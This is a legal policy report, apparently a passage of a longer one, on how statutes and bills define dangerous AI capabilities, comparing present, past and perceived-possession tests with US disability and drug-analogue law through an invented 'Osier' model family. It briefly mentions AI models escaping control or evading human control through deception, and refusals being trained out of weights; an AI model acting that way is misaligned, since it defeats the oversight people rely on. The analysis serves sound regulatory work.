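# How Laws Define Dangerous AI Capabilities: Present, Past and Perceived Possession

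## What a legal definition of a dangerous AI capability has to do

In the past few years, governments have begun writing rules for the small class of AI models capable enough that they might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. These are usually called frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its AI Act, and several bills are before the US Congress. All of these laws and bills need a way to separate the models that call for regulation from those that don't, which the law firm Cravath (2026) describes as a threshold question behind every AI policy.

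A law can define the models it covers by what they can do. This report calls an ability that could enable severe harm a hazardous capability. The present test covers models that have such a capability now. The past test covers models that had one earlier, or that a developer made from a model that had one. The perceived test covers models that a developer or official believes or suspects to have one, or cannot show to lack one. These tests give the same result for some models but different results for many others, and an invented example shows why.

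### One model family, different answers

A company trains a large model called Osier by running it over enormous amounts of text and code and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand or has a full list of them when training ends. The company keeps this version, Osier Research, in-house and unrestricted. The company's security staff find that the model could help with a serious cyberattack.

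For its customers the company makes Osier Public. Engineers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on a much smaller set of examples, in this case examples of turning down requests for attack code. They also put a filter in front of it. Refusals and filters are both safeguards: they stop users from reaching a capability without removing it from the model. (Fine-tuning works in either direction. Someone with a copy of the weights may be able to train the refusals back out.)

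The company also trains Osier Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on Osier Research's answers. Nobody has run capability tests on it. A capability test gives a model tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a practice network, and scores the result. The score depends on the testers as well as the model, since a model will usually get further if testers give it good tools, careful instructions and many attempts rather than one. Testers call this effort elicitation.

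An official who has heard about Osier Research now suspects all three.

| | Has the capability now? | Had it, or came from a model that had it? | Does someone believe it has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osier Research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Osier Public | Depends on whether a blocked capability counts | Yes | Yes |
| Osier Mini | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes, if learning from another model's answers counts as descent | Yes, though perhaps on weaker grounds than the law requires |

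Osier Research is the only easy case. With Osier Public, the company can argue in good faith that a model which refuses every dangerous request doesn't have the capability in any sense that matters to the public. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 ruled out that argument by covering models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. If a law has no such provision, a court or an agency has to decide whether a model with safeguards still counts as having the capability.

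Osier Mini is harder, because nobody knows yet whether it is dangerous. If it is, a present test doesn't cover it in practice until someone runs the right experiment. If it is harmless, a past test may still cover it because of its parent, and a perceived test may cover it because the official suspects it is dangerous. So choosing a test partly means choosing whether the public bears the risk that a dangerous model stays outside the law or the developer bears the risk that a harmless one falls inside it.

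### The jobs a definition can do

A definition's purpose determines which of those mistakes is tolerable. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret laws, treats definitions as legal tools rather than technical descriptions and assumes that no single definition of AI is the correct one. Legislators have often defined AI badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviewed one hundred official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions that would count a basic calculator as AI, and another third had no definition.

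The most basic function of a legal definition of a dangerous capability is to determine whom the law covers. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does this by the amount of computation used to develop a model, regardless of what the model can do. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not yet law, would have the Secretary of Commerce set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks.

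A definition can also trigger a duty for someone the law already covers. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they respond to the results. The House bill would give a developer seven days to report an event once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that the event has occurred. Reportable events include capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the Secretary had designated the Osier models, the security staff's finding about Osier Research would start the seven-day period, but the official's suspicion would not, because only the developer's belief counts under this provision.

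The remaining job is to help decide who is liable, meaning who pays or faces a penalty, when something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state bill on product liability for AI. The stated reasoning is that developers are best placed to prevent harm because they alone have access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and a power to block unsafe models. In a lawsuit over Osier, a capability definition could settle what the company should have checked before release.

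These jobs can conflict. A company that expects its own capability report to be used as evidence in court has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. The House bill addresses this by, in effect, separating the reporting trigger from liability. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could not use a report against the developer that filed it, but the developer would still be liable for the underlying conduct if someone could prove it from independent information.

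Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. If coverage depends on whether a model currently has a dangerous capability, the definition does poorly on all three criteria. Osier's maker couldn't have known the answer before training, needed specialists to find it afterwards, and holds most of the evidence. The same test seems much better suited to triggering a duty for developers the law already covers, since the purpose is then to make them check for the capability.

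### Statutes, regulations, orders and bills

Who writes a definition matters almost as much as its wording. A statute is a law that a legislature enacts, such as SB 53. The EU AI Act is also a statute in this sense, because the EU's legislature enacted it, although the EU calls it a "regulation". An agency regulation is a rule that a government department issues, normally under authority that a statute gives it. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. A bill is a proposed law that binds nobody until it passes.

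*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the trade-off between putting a definition in a statute and putting it in a regulation. Statutes are hard to pass, but that process gives them democratic legitimacy and better protection in court. Agencies can write more detailed definitions and revise them more easily, though a regulation generally cannot override the statute above it. Revision can still be slow, because a US agency must usually publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them. This can take from several months to several years, by which time the models will have changed. Many regimes therefore use both, with a broad definition in the statute and a technical one in a regulation.

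Executive orders are quicker still, and easier to undo. Order 14110 contained a broad definition based on dangerous capabilities, directed the Commerce Department to write the technical version, and set a compute threshold to use in the meantime. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Order 14409 of June 2026 instead calls for a classified process to benchmark the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the Director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, 2026). The order did not include the finished definition, and agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to produce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

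Bills deserve attention even when they fail, because drafters copy from them. Adams and colleagues found that drafters had reused definitions, unchanged or lightly modified, in laws with quite different goals, often with little visibility into the assumptions behind them. For example, SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version virtually identical to California's and New York's. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has nearly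 the same wording.

### Why capabilities are harder to define than chemicals or weapons

US chemicals law shows how clear a legal category can be. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies make or have made in the country. Any substance not on the list is legally "new", and nobody may manufacture it without a license. This works because a chemical substance has a fixed structure that any competent laboratory can confirm. Many weapons also have properties that can be checked directly. An inspector can examine a missile and measure its range.

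A model's capabilities aren't fixed in this way, and developers generally can't measure them until training is over. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection, so they defined frontier models as those that could have such capabilities, rather than only those that do. Many of the precautions they wanted have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. But "could" is vague, and they conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use. They also thought in 2023 that no deployed model yet had capabilities so severe. Three years later, a presidential order has directed the NSA to set a threshold for them.

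Even after training, a capability may show up only when skilled people go looking for it. If testers get Osier Mini to break into a practice network, they have strong evidence that it can, but if they fail, they have learned only that they could not make it happen with the skills, tools and time they had. General benchmark scores are not much of a guide either, because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, some systems might score poorly on them and still have dangerous capabilities in particular areas.

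Capabilities also change after release. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, SB 1047, lists ways to modify what a model can do: fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards, or combining it with other software. Some of these leave the weights unchanged. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, sets no fixed compute threshold, and accepts that the boundary moves with tools, permissions and operating environments. This is probably the more accurate picture of the technology, but it is awkward for a statute because the same weights could fall inside the law on one company's servers and outside it on another's.

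### Compute for capability, capability for risk

Legislators ultimately care about risk, the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Some industries express it as a number. For example, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reported in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They judged estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to use in this way.

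Lawmakers therefore use capability as a stand-in for risk. Capability is easier to evaluate than risk, but evaluating it is still slow and uncertain, and it comes too late for any rule that has to apply before training. Lawmakers then need a stand-in for capability as well, and for this they can use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which a developer can estimate before the run begins. Existing definitions differ in which of these measures they use. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several popular definitions of frontier AI, including ones based on relative capability, on capability combined with risk, and on compute, and concludes that there is still no agreed definition.

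Better training methods produce the same abilities from less compute, so a compute threshold that was sensible one year lets capable models through the next. The Center for Data Innovation complains that models with identical capabilities may face different rules as a result. Developers of harmless models pay what it calls a compliance tax, while risky models can fall outside the rules. Osier Mini, with a small training run and much of its parent's skill, could be one of those risky models. US export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

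Risk also depends on who can use a system and whether its safeguards work, so capability alone doesn't determine which of two systems is riskier. Osier Research and Osier Public may have the same underlying ability, but a few dozen employees can use the first, while millions of customers can use the second through safeguards that may or may not hold.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures. They would use risk estimates mostly to help decide where to set the capability triggers, at least until the estimates improve. The FRONTIER Act is structured similarly. Compute determines which models count as frontier models, and large developers must then assess whether each one "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". A separate term, "imminent catastrophic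 risk", refers to a danger that is present or impending.

### No single clause joins the tests

US disability law covers present, past and perceived possession in one definition, which protects a person who has an impairment, has a record of one, or is regarded as having one. Two rounds of searching found no AI statute that does the same for dangerous capabilities, though a legislature may have drafted one. AI laws instead spread these tests across separate provisions, often only in partial form.

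SB 53 applies the present test by requiring an assessment of whether a model "has capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes something like the perceived test, since the risk must be "foreseeable and material" but need not have led to any harm. The law includes the past test only in part. When a developer modifies an earlier model, the compute used for the original counts toward the threshold, but the law does not consider what the original could do.

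The closest thing to a joint clause is in an early version of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 after many amendments. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer would have had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that the covered model has a hazardous capability" or may come close to having one. This puts a present test (whether the model has the capability) inside a perceived one (whether the developer can rule that out). But the bill exempted models derived from other models, which is where a past test would have applied.

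## How courts have read three-part definitions in disability and drug law

Two older American definitions do put several tests into one clause, and courts have had decades to find the weak points in the wording. The definition of disability is used to protect people from discrimination. The definition of a controlled substance analogue lets prosecutors treat a new drug as if it were already on the federal list of controlled drugs.

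### Present, past and perceived disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) forbids employers and many other organizations from discriminating against people because of disability. Its definition of disability, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, has three parts, and meeting any one of them is enough. A person meets the present test if a physical or mental impairment "substantially limits one or more major life activities", such as seeing, walking or working. They meet the past test if they have a record of such an impairment, and the perceived test if others regard them as having one.

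The three parts date from 1974. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 was mainly meant to help disabled people into work, and its definition covered only people whose disability limited their employability and who were likely to benefit from vocational rehabilitation. But section 504 of the Act also banned discrimination in federally funded programs, including schools, housing and health care. According to the history in the Supreme Court's *School Board of Nassau County, Florida v. Arline* (1987), Congress concluded that a definition written for job training was too narrow for a ban on discrimination. It added people with a record of an impairment and people whom others regard as impaired, some of whom may have no incapacity.

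### A teacher with tuberculosis

Gene Arline taught elementary school in Nassau County, Florida, from 1966 to 1979. She was hospitalized with tuberculosis in 1957, and the disease then stayed in remission for 20 years. Tests found it active again in 1977 and twice in 1978. The school board suspended her with pay after the second and third relapses, and dismissed her in 1979 because the disease kept coming back. She sued under section 504.

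The board conceded that the 1957 hospital stay gave her a record of an impairment. It argued that the record didn't matter because it had dismissed her for the danger she posed to others, not for any loss of ability. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Her contagiousness and her impairment came from the same disease, and the majority thought it unfair to let an employer distinguish between the two to justify dismissing her. A hospital stay 22 years before the dismissal was enough to bring her within the definition. In a footnote, the majority summarized the three parts of the definition by describing the Act as covering an impairment "whether actual, past, or perceived".

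This didn't get Arline her job back, because Section 504 protects only people who are "otherwise qualified" for the job. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether she was. The judge was to consider how the disease spreads, how long a carrier stays infectious, how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On these questions, the judge was normally to defer to the reasonable medical judgments of public health officials. Section 504 would not require a school to put a teacher with active, contagious tuberculosis in a classroom of young children.

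The majority had good reason to keep the two questions separate. If the definition excluded everyone with a contagious disease, people merely accused of being contagious could never get the medical evidence examined. Chief Justice Rehnquist answered in dissent that Congress must be unambiguous when it attaches conditions to federal money, and that nothing in the Act made contagiousness a handicap.

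### Twin pilots and their glasses

The ADA used the same three parts and applied them to private employers. The Supreme Court considered them in *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.* (1999). Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton were twin sisters with severe myopia. They could not see well enough to drive without glasses or contact lenses, but had 20/20 vision or better with them. In 1992 they applied to be pilots at United. The airline ended their interviews because it required uncorrected vision of 20/100 or better and theirs was 20/200 or worse.

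The sisters lost, again by seven votes to two. On the present test, the Court had to decide whether to judge their eyesight with or without glasses. Federal agencies had issued guidelines in favor of judging it without glasses, but the majority rejected the guidelines, partly because the statute uses the present tense. An impairment must be one that "substantially limits" a major life activity, so a person must be "presently -- not potentially or hypothetically" limited. The majority also thought that ignoring treatment would push courts into judging people by their diagnosis, so that every diabetic would count as disabled, including those whose insulin kept them well.

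The reason that the majority called critical was a number. Congress had written into the ADA a finding that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. A count that looked at health conditions regardless of treatment came to more than 160 million, and 100 million people needed corrective lenses alone. The majority inferred that Congress couldn't have meant to include people whose treatment worked. Drafters tend to think of findings as scene-setting, but this one ended up limiting the definition. (A legislature that wrote "about ten companies" into the findings of an AI law might see a court use the figure in the same way.)

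The sisters' argument under the perceived test failed too. The majority held that United had to believe their eyesight substantially limited them, which for the activity of working meant believing it shut them out of a broad class of jobs. "Global airline pilot" was a single job, and they could still have worked as regional pilots or flight instructors. The perceived test therefore had the same high threshold as the present test, except that the plaintiff had to show that the employer believed it was met. The combined result was odd because the Court denied the sisters protection based on their eyesight with glasses, although United had turned them away for their eyesight without glasses.

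### What Congress changed in 2008

Congress overrode much of this in the ADA Amendments Act, which President George W. Bush signed in September 2008. The Act left the three-part definition substantively the same, as the ADA National Network's *What Does It Mean to Be "Regarded as Having an Impairment"* explains, but changed the instructions for interpreting it.

Under the amended text, courts must ignore the benefits of treatment, except those of ordinary glasses and contact lenses. An impairment in remission now counts if it "would substantially limit a major life activity when active", so courts must now ask the hypothetical question that the Court refused to ask in 1999. Congress also expressly rejected the Court's reasoning in *Sutton* on the perceived test and returned to the broader view in *Arline*. A plaintiff no longer has to show how severe the employer thought the impairment was.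 It is enough that the employer took a prohibited action because of a real or imagined impairment.

Congress also told courts to read the definition broadly, and said lawsuits should focus on whether organizations had met their obligations rather than whether the plaintiff qualified as disabled. Regulators then published lists of qualifying conditions. A Justice Department rule for businesses open to the public, the eCFR's *Definition of "disability"*, names deafness, epilepsy, cancer and diabetes among the conditions that will virtually always qualify. The *Sutton* majority had used automatic coverage of diabetics as its example of a bad result.

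The sisters would still fail the present test today because ordinary lenses fully correct their sight. They would have a much better argument under the perceived test, since United rejected them for an impairment.

### Mitigating measures, minor impairments and weaker remedies

Three details of the current disability law deal with problems that anyone drafting a capability definition will also have.

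The first is the treatment of mitigating measures, such as medication, prosthetic limbs, hearing aids and learned ways of coping. Courts ignore the benefits of these measures, but under the eCFR rule they may still consider harmful side effects, so the rule consistently favors coverage. Congress made an exception for glasses, which are common and usually work completely. It defined them as lenses meant to fully correct vision and let courts consider them. The exception shows that a drafter can count some measures and ignore others, and safeguards on AI models raise the same choice.

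The exception for impairments that are "transitory and minor" applies only to the perceived test. An impairment is transitory if it lasts, or is likely to last, six months or less. The employer or business must prove that the impairment is both transitory and minor by an objective standard. An employer that dismisses someone because it wrongly believes they have HIV can't use the exception by showing that it sincerely thought HIV was transitory and minor, because the exception depends on what HIV would actually be like. If the employer had believed the person had flu, the exception would probably apply. Without such a limit, the broad perceived test of 2008 would have covered dismissals over a cold.

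The remedies depend on which test a person meets. People who meet the present test can ask for reasonable accommodation, meaning changes to the job or workplace that let them do the work. Under the Justice Department's rule, people who meet the past test may be entitled to the equivalent from a business if they need it because of the past disability. People who meet only the perceived test are not entitled to accommodation, as the EEOC (2011), which enforces the ADA's employment rules, confirmed in its regulations, but they can still sue over a dismissal or a refusal to hire. This makes some sense, because an employer can stop acting on a false belief but has nothing to accommodate in someone who has no impairment.

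The EEOC now treats the perceived test as the main route for anyone who doesn't need accommodation. Since 2008 it has been the easiest of the three tests to meet, and it has the lightest consequences. A plaintiff who meets it still has to prove discrimination to establish liability.

### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

US drug law has a different problem, closer to the one AI regulators face. The Controlled Substances Act lists drugs in schedules, and for a long time an underground chemist could change a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally. Congress created an emergency procedure for adding new drugs, but it was still too slow. Judge Richard Wesley, concurring in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Demott* (2018), quoted a Senate report that called the procedure "entirely reactive" because it could start only after a drug had proved a severe risk. A House report put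 the delay between spotting a drug and listing it at three to five months. An agency that tried to list dangerous AI models by name would have similar trouble keeping up.

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 therefore covers drugs that aren't listed. If someone means an analogue for human consumption, the law treats it like a drug in schedule I, the strictest category. The definition, at 21 U.S.C. 802(32)(A), has three clauses:

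- (i) the substance has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a drug in schedule I or II;
- (ii) it has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, the effect of such a drug; or
- (iii) a particular person "represents or intends" it to have such an effect.

Clause (ii) is a present test. Clause (iii) is a kind of perceived test, but it depends on what the seller claims or intends, not on what an official believes. Clause (i) does not exactly match any of the three tests for AI. Like a past test based on parentage, it covers a substance because of its relation to something already known to be dangerous.

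The statute has an "or" between clauses (ii) and (iii), but no conjunction between (i) and (ii). If meeting any one clause is enough, a person can commit a serious drug crime by selling something harmless and lying about it.

### Candle wax, vitamins and the word "or"

In April 1999, Richard Hodge and Akil Greig sold candle wax and flour to an undercover agent in the US Virgin Islands for $800, claiming it was an ounce of crack cocaine. The trial judge held that a substance had to meet only one clause of the definition of a controlled substance analogue, and a jury convicted both men of dealing in one. The Third Circuit's decision on appeal, *United States v. Hodge* (2003), is one of the fullest discussions of whether one clause is enough.

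Good arguments supported the trial judge's reading. An "or" before the last item in a list normally makes every item an alternative. Clauses (ii) and (iii) can each be read as describing "a substance", the word that introduces the whole list. An early House draft had an "and" after the structure clause, but Congress removed it.

Hodge and Greig argued that the definition requires both a similar structure and either a similar effect or a claimed one. The appeals court agreed, though it admitted that many people would read the text the other way. It noted that elsewhere in the same section, Congress had put "or" after every item when it wanted alternatives. It thought the missing "and" was probably a slip, since another House version had lost the "or" as well. It also relied heavily on the law's purpose, because legislators had talked about chemists who tinker with molecules and nobody had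 mentioned fake drugs. If one clause were enough, caffeine and alcohol could be analogues because of their effects, and powdered sugar could become one whenever somebody passed it off as cocaine. Even if the court had remained unsure, it would have ruled for the defendants, because courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

Much of Hodge's sentence depended on this. The court reversed his drug convictions, which carried 21 months, and his gun conviction, which required an underlying drug crime and carried a further ten years.

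Other courts had faced the same problem. In *United States v. Clifford* (E.D. Va. 2002), the defendants had sold pills of ginseng and vitamin B as ecstasy, and the judge observed that their guilt depended entirely on how to read the definition. In *United States v. Turcotte* (2005), the Seventh Circuit joined the vast majority of federal courts that had considered the question in requiring a similar chemical structure in every case. Only one appeals court had stated the test the other way, and it did so without discussion.

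In *Turcotte*, James Turcotte had sold a supplement containing two chemicals, GBL and BD, that prosecutors called analogues of the drug GHB. Because it was uncertain how to read the "or" in the definition, the trial judge had the jury decide separately whether each chemical met each of the three clauses. GBL met all three. BD met only one, because it had a similar effect to GHB but a different structure. BD was therefore an analogue under only one reading of "or", but the conviction could stand on GBL under either reading.

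### What a seller has to know

The Supreme Court has not settled what the "or" means. It came close in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces, but the government accepted the two-requirement reading and the Court assumed it was correct. The case concerned what a defendant must know to be convicted. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. Some of the labels said that the product was not for human consumption, or that it contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. McFadden argued that he hadn't known the law covered what he sold. The jury convicted him on all nine counts, and the appeals court upheld the convictions, reasoning that prosecutors only had to show he meant people to consume the powders.

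The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. A defendant must know that he is dealing with "a controlled substance". Prosecutors can prove this by showing that he knew federal drug law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was. Or they can show that he knew the features that make it an analogue, meaning its similar structure and its similar (or claimed) effect, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. Knowing only that the substance was illegal under some law is not sufficient. Prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence, such as signs that he hid his activities or knew that customs officers would seize the package. The Court sent McFadden's case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty jury instructions had mattered.

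Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that, for listed drugs, merely knowing which drug one is selling should be enough. He offered readers a quiz. Dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take recreationally. Which one is a controlled substance? (It is hydrocodone.)

Later that year, then-Judge Neil Gorsuch applied the ruling in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Makkar* (2015). Two men who ran a convenience store in Oklahoma had sold incense that prosecutors called an analogue. Prosecutors had no evidence that the men knew anything about its chemistry, so they persuaded the trial judge to tell the jury that it could infer knowledge of a similar structure from knowledge of a similar effect. Gorsuch called this a hasty generalization, since two drugs, such as Tylenol and aspirin, can have the same effect without being chemically alike.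 The trial judge had also excluded evidence that the men had offered to let state officers test the incense and to stop selling it until the results came back. The appeals court held that this was a mistake too, because people who know what is in a product have little reason to ask the police to test it.

*Demott* resolved some of what *McFadden* had left unclear. Three men had bought and sold two stimulants from China, which the conspirators called "tanning sessions" in code. The Second Circuit held that a defendant need not know which statute he is breaking, as long as he knows that federal drug laws control the substance. It also allowed prosecutors to compare a chemical's structure with that of one listed drug and its effect with that of another. But it ordered new trials for the two men who had been tried by a jury, because the judge had told jurors that knowledge of the law was not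 an element of the offense.

### When the perceived test becomes a burden

If a law on dangerous AI copied the ADA's three-part definition and replaced "impairment" with "hazardous capability," the perceived test would have the opposite effect. In disability law, that test protects a person from someone else's mistaken belief. In the AI law, it would impose duties on a developer because of an official's belief, which may also be mistaken. The regulator would be in much the same position as the Nassau County school board, acting on a fear that may or may not be justified, but the law would give it power, whereas the ADA makes the fearful party answer for its actions.

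Some features of the ADA make no sense after this reversal. Under the ADA, it doesn't matter whether the belief is true, because acting on it is wrong either way. A hazard law is meant to identify dangerous models, so it matters whether the official is right. The law therefore needs to specify what grounds an official must have and how a developer can show that the belief is wrong. It must also drop the instruction to read the definition as broadly as possible, or at least justify it separately, because broad coverage protects more people under the ADA but would regulate more harmless models under a hazard law.

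The past test needs similar care. Arline's hospital record still counted after 22 years, and nobody had a reason to want it to expire. The eCFR rule also covers people misclassified as having an impairment. That is sensible when the purpose is to protect people from false records, but in a hazard law the same rule would leave a developer regulated because of a laboratory's error. If a laboratory wrongly found that Osier Mini, one of the invented models, could break into networks, a past test copied from the ADA would cover the model permanently.

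Other lessons do carry over. The plainest is that a drafter who wants three alternatives should put "or" after the first part as well as the second, or add a sentence like the one in the Justice Department's rule that lets a person qualify under "any one or more" of the parts. The ADA's definition has the same layout as the drug definition, with three items and a single "or" before the last. In *Sutton* the Supreme Court readily read the ADA's items as three alternatives, but most courts have refused to read the drug definition that way, mostly because of its context and purpose. I expect a developer facing penalties under a hazard law would contest an ambiguous "or", and courts might well side with the developer, at least if the penalties were criminal.

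The law should also state whether mitigating measures count. *Sutton* and the 2008 amendments resolved this in opposite ways, and both rules were workable. The nine years of trouble arose because the statute had made the answer depend on a verb tense. A definition that uses "has a capability" raises the same problem, because it is also in the present tense.

*Arline*'s separation of coverage from consequences seems even more useful for AI than for disability. A broad definition is tolerable if at first it only requires someone to examine the model. The four medical questions translate fairly directly into how the harm would come about, how long the exposure would last, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The ADA gives less to people who meet only the perceived test, because they have no impairment to accommodate. A hazard law should also require less of a developer when the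 only evidence is somebody's belief, though the reason there is that the belief may be wrong. Such a belief would more easily justify an order to run tests than a ban on release.

Only part of the ADA's "transitory and minor" exception carries over to a hazard law. An objective test works in either setting. But the ADA makes the party that acted on the belief prove the exception, and in a hazard law an official would then have to prove that a model is harmless. The developer is the more natural party to bear that burden because it has the model and most of the evidence.

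Drug law is the better guide to punishment because it already imposes burdens and so doesn't need reversing. Under *McFadden*'s approach, Osier's maker would know enough about Osier Research, because its own security staff found the capability. Knowing what the parent model could do would not be enough for Osier Mini, because Gorsuch rejected that kind of inference from one shared trait to another. But this approach rewards a company for not looking for dangerous capabilities, so a hazard law that punishes only knowing violations also needs a separate duty to test.

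In the wax and flour cases, courts found it absurd to punish people over a substance that everyone in the courtroom knew was harmless. But nobody knows whether an untested model is harmless, and it may turn out to be what the official fears. The absurdity argument is therefore strong against punishing a developer on belief alone, but much weaker against requiring the developer to find out whether the model is dangerous.

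## Present possession: how laws describe a capability that a model has

Before a regulator can order a developer to find out whether a model is dangerous, the law has to describe what the developer should look for, and that description is the present test. Most attempts since 2023 to define "has a dangerous capability" have needed several clauses, and California's drafters once rewrote their definition twice in a single month.

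### The parts of a present test

Osier's security staff found that Osier Research could help with a serious cyberattack. Anyone who wants to turn that finding into a legal definition has to settle five things:

- which harms the law lists, and whether the list ends with a catch-all for harms nobody thought of;
- how severe the harm must be, since crashing a bakery's website and blacking out a city are both cyberattacks;
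- how much the model must contribute, which could mean running the whole attack, writing one essential part of it or tidying up the attacker's code;
- what to compare the model with, because an attacker who could get the same help from a textbook gains little from it; and
- whether the model counts only as it stands, or also as it would be after someone had modified it.

Comparison and modification both introduce a hypothetical into a test written in the present tense. In *Sutton*, a case about pilots' glasses, the Supreme Court read a present-tense verb as excluding hypotheticals, so a drafter who wants them to count should include them explicitly.

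### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order regulated what it called dual-use foundation models. The order was revoked in January 2025, but its definition of the term touches on all five elements.

The definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces in full, requires a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), broad training data and a wide range of uses. The model must also meet a capability requirement, which is that it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that could seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws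 automatically; and evading human control through deception.

The weapons example is the best drafted of these because it specifies the user. "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" implies a comparison that someone could run between novices with the model and novices without it. A model that helped only trained virologists would fall outside the example, though perhaps not outside the general words before it. The cyber example implies no such comparison, so read literally, it covers a model that finds flaws no better than the scanning software attackers already have.

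"Could be easily modified" deals with the *Sutton* problem directly, and it would probably cover Osier Public if outsiders could get the weights and train the refusals away. But the order didn't define "easily", which could refer to money, time or skill. If a researcher publishes a way to remove refusals that takes less money, time or skill, every model it works on becomes easier to modify, and some might then meet the definition even though nobody has changed them. Osier Mini might fall outside the definition because it has too few parameters.

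The order was least specific about severity, requiring a "serious risk" without giving a number of deaths or dollars. *Legal Considerations* points out that nobody can determine objectively and with much certainty whether a model performs at a "high level" on dangerous tasks. In the meantime, the order's reporting duties used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the capability wording never had much practical effect.

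### "Hazardous capability" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was more ambitious. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and for its first four months the central term was "hazardous capability". In the April 8 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), this meant the capability of a covered model "to be used to enable" any of four harms:

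- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in ways that would break the criminal law if a human did the same; and
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

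The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were those trained with more than 10^26 operations and those that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as such models.

Several duties depended on this clause. A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability in advance (a test that belongs with perceived possession) had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and test it after training. It also had to hold off training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use the capability to cause one of the harms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, notes that a new state office was to draft jury instructions for lawsuits by people "injured by a hazardous capability". People are injured when somebody uses a capability or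 the model acts on it, not by the capability as such, so the bill was already blurring the capability with its use.

Each element had a weakness. Deaths alone could meet the severity threshold only for harms involving weapons. A cyberattack that killed a great many people in hospitals but did only $300 million of damage would have had to qualify under the catch-all provision. The text also left "mass casualties" undefined.

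The comparison was with a world that had no covered models, rather than with the actual world. So if ten companies released equally knowledgeable models, none of them could argue that its own model made no difference because the other nine were available.

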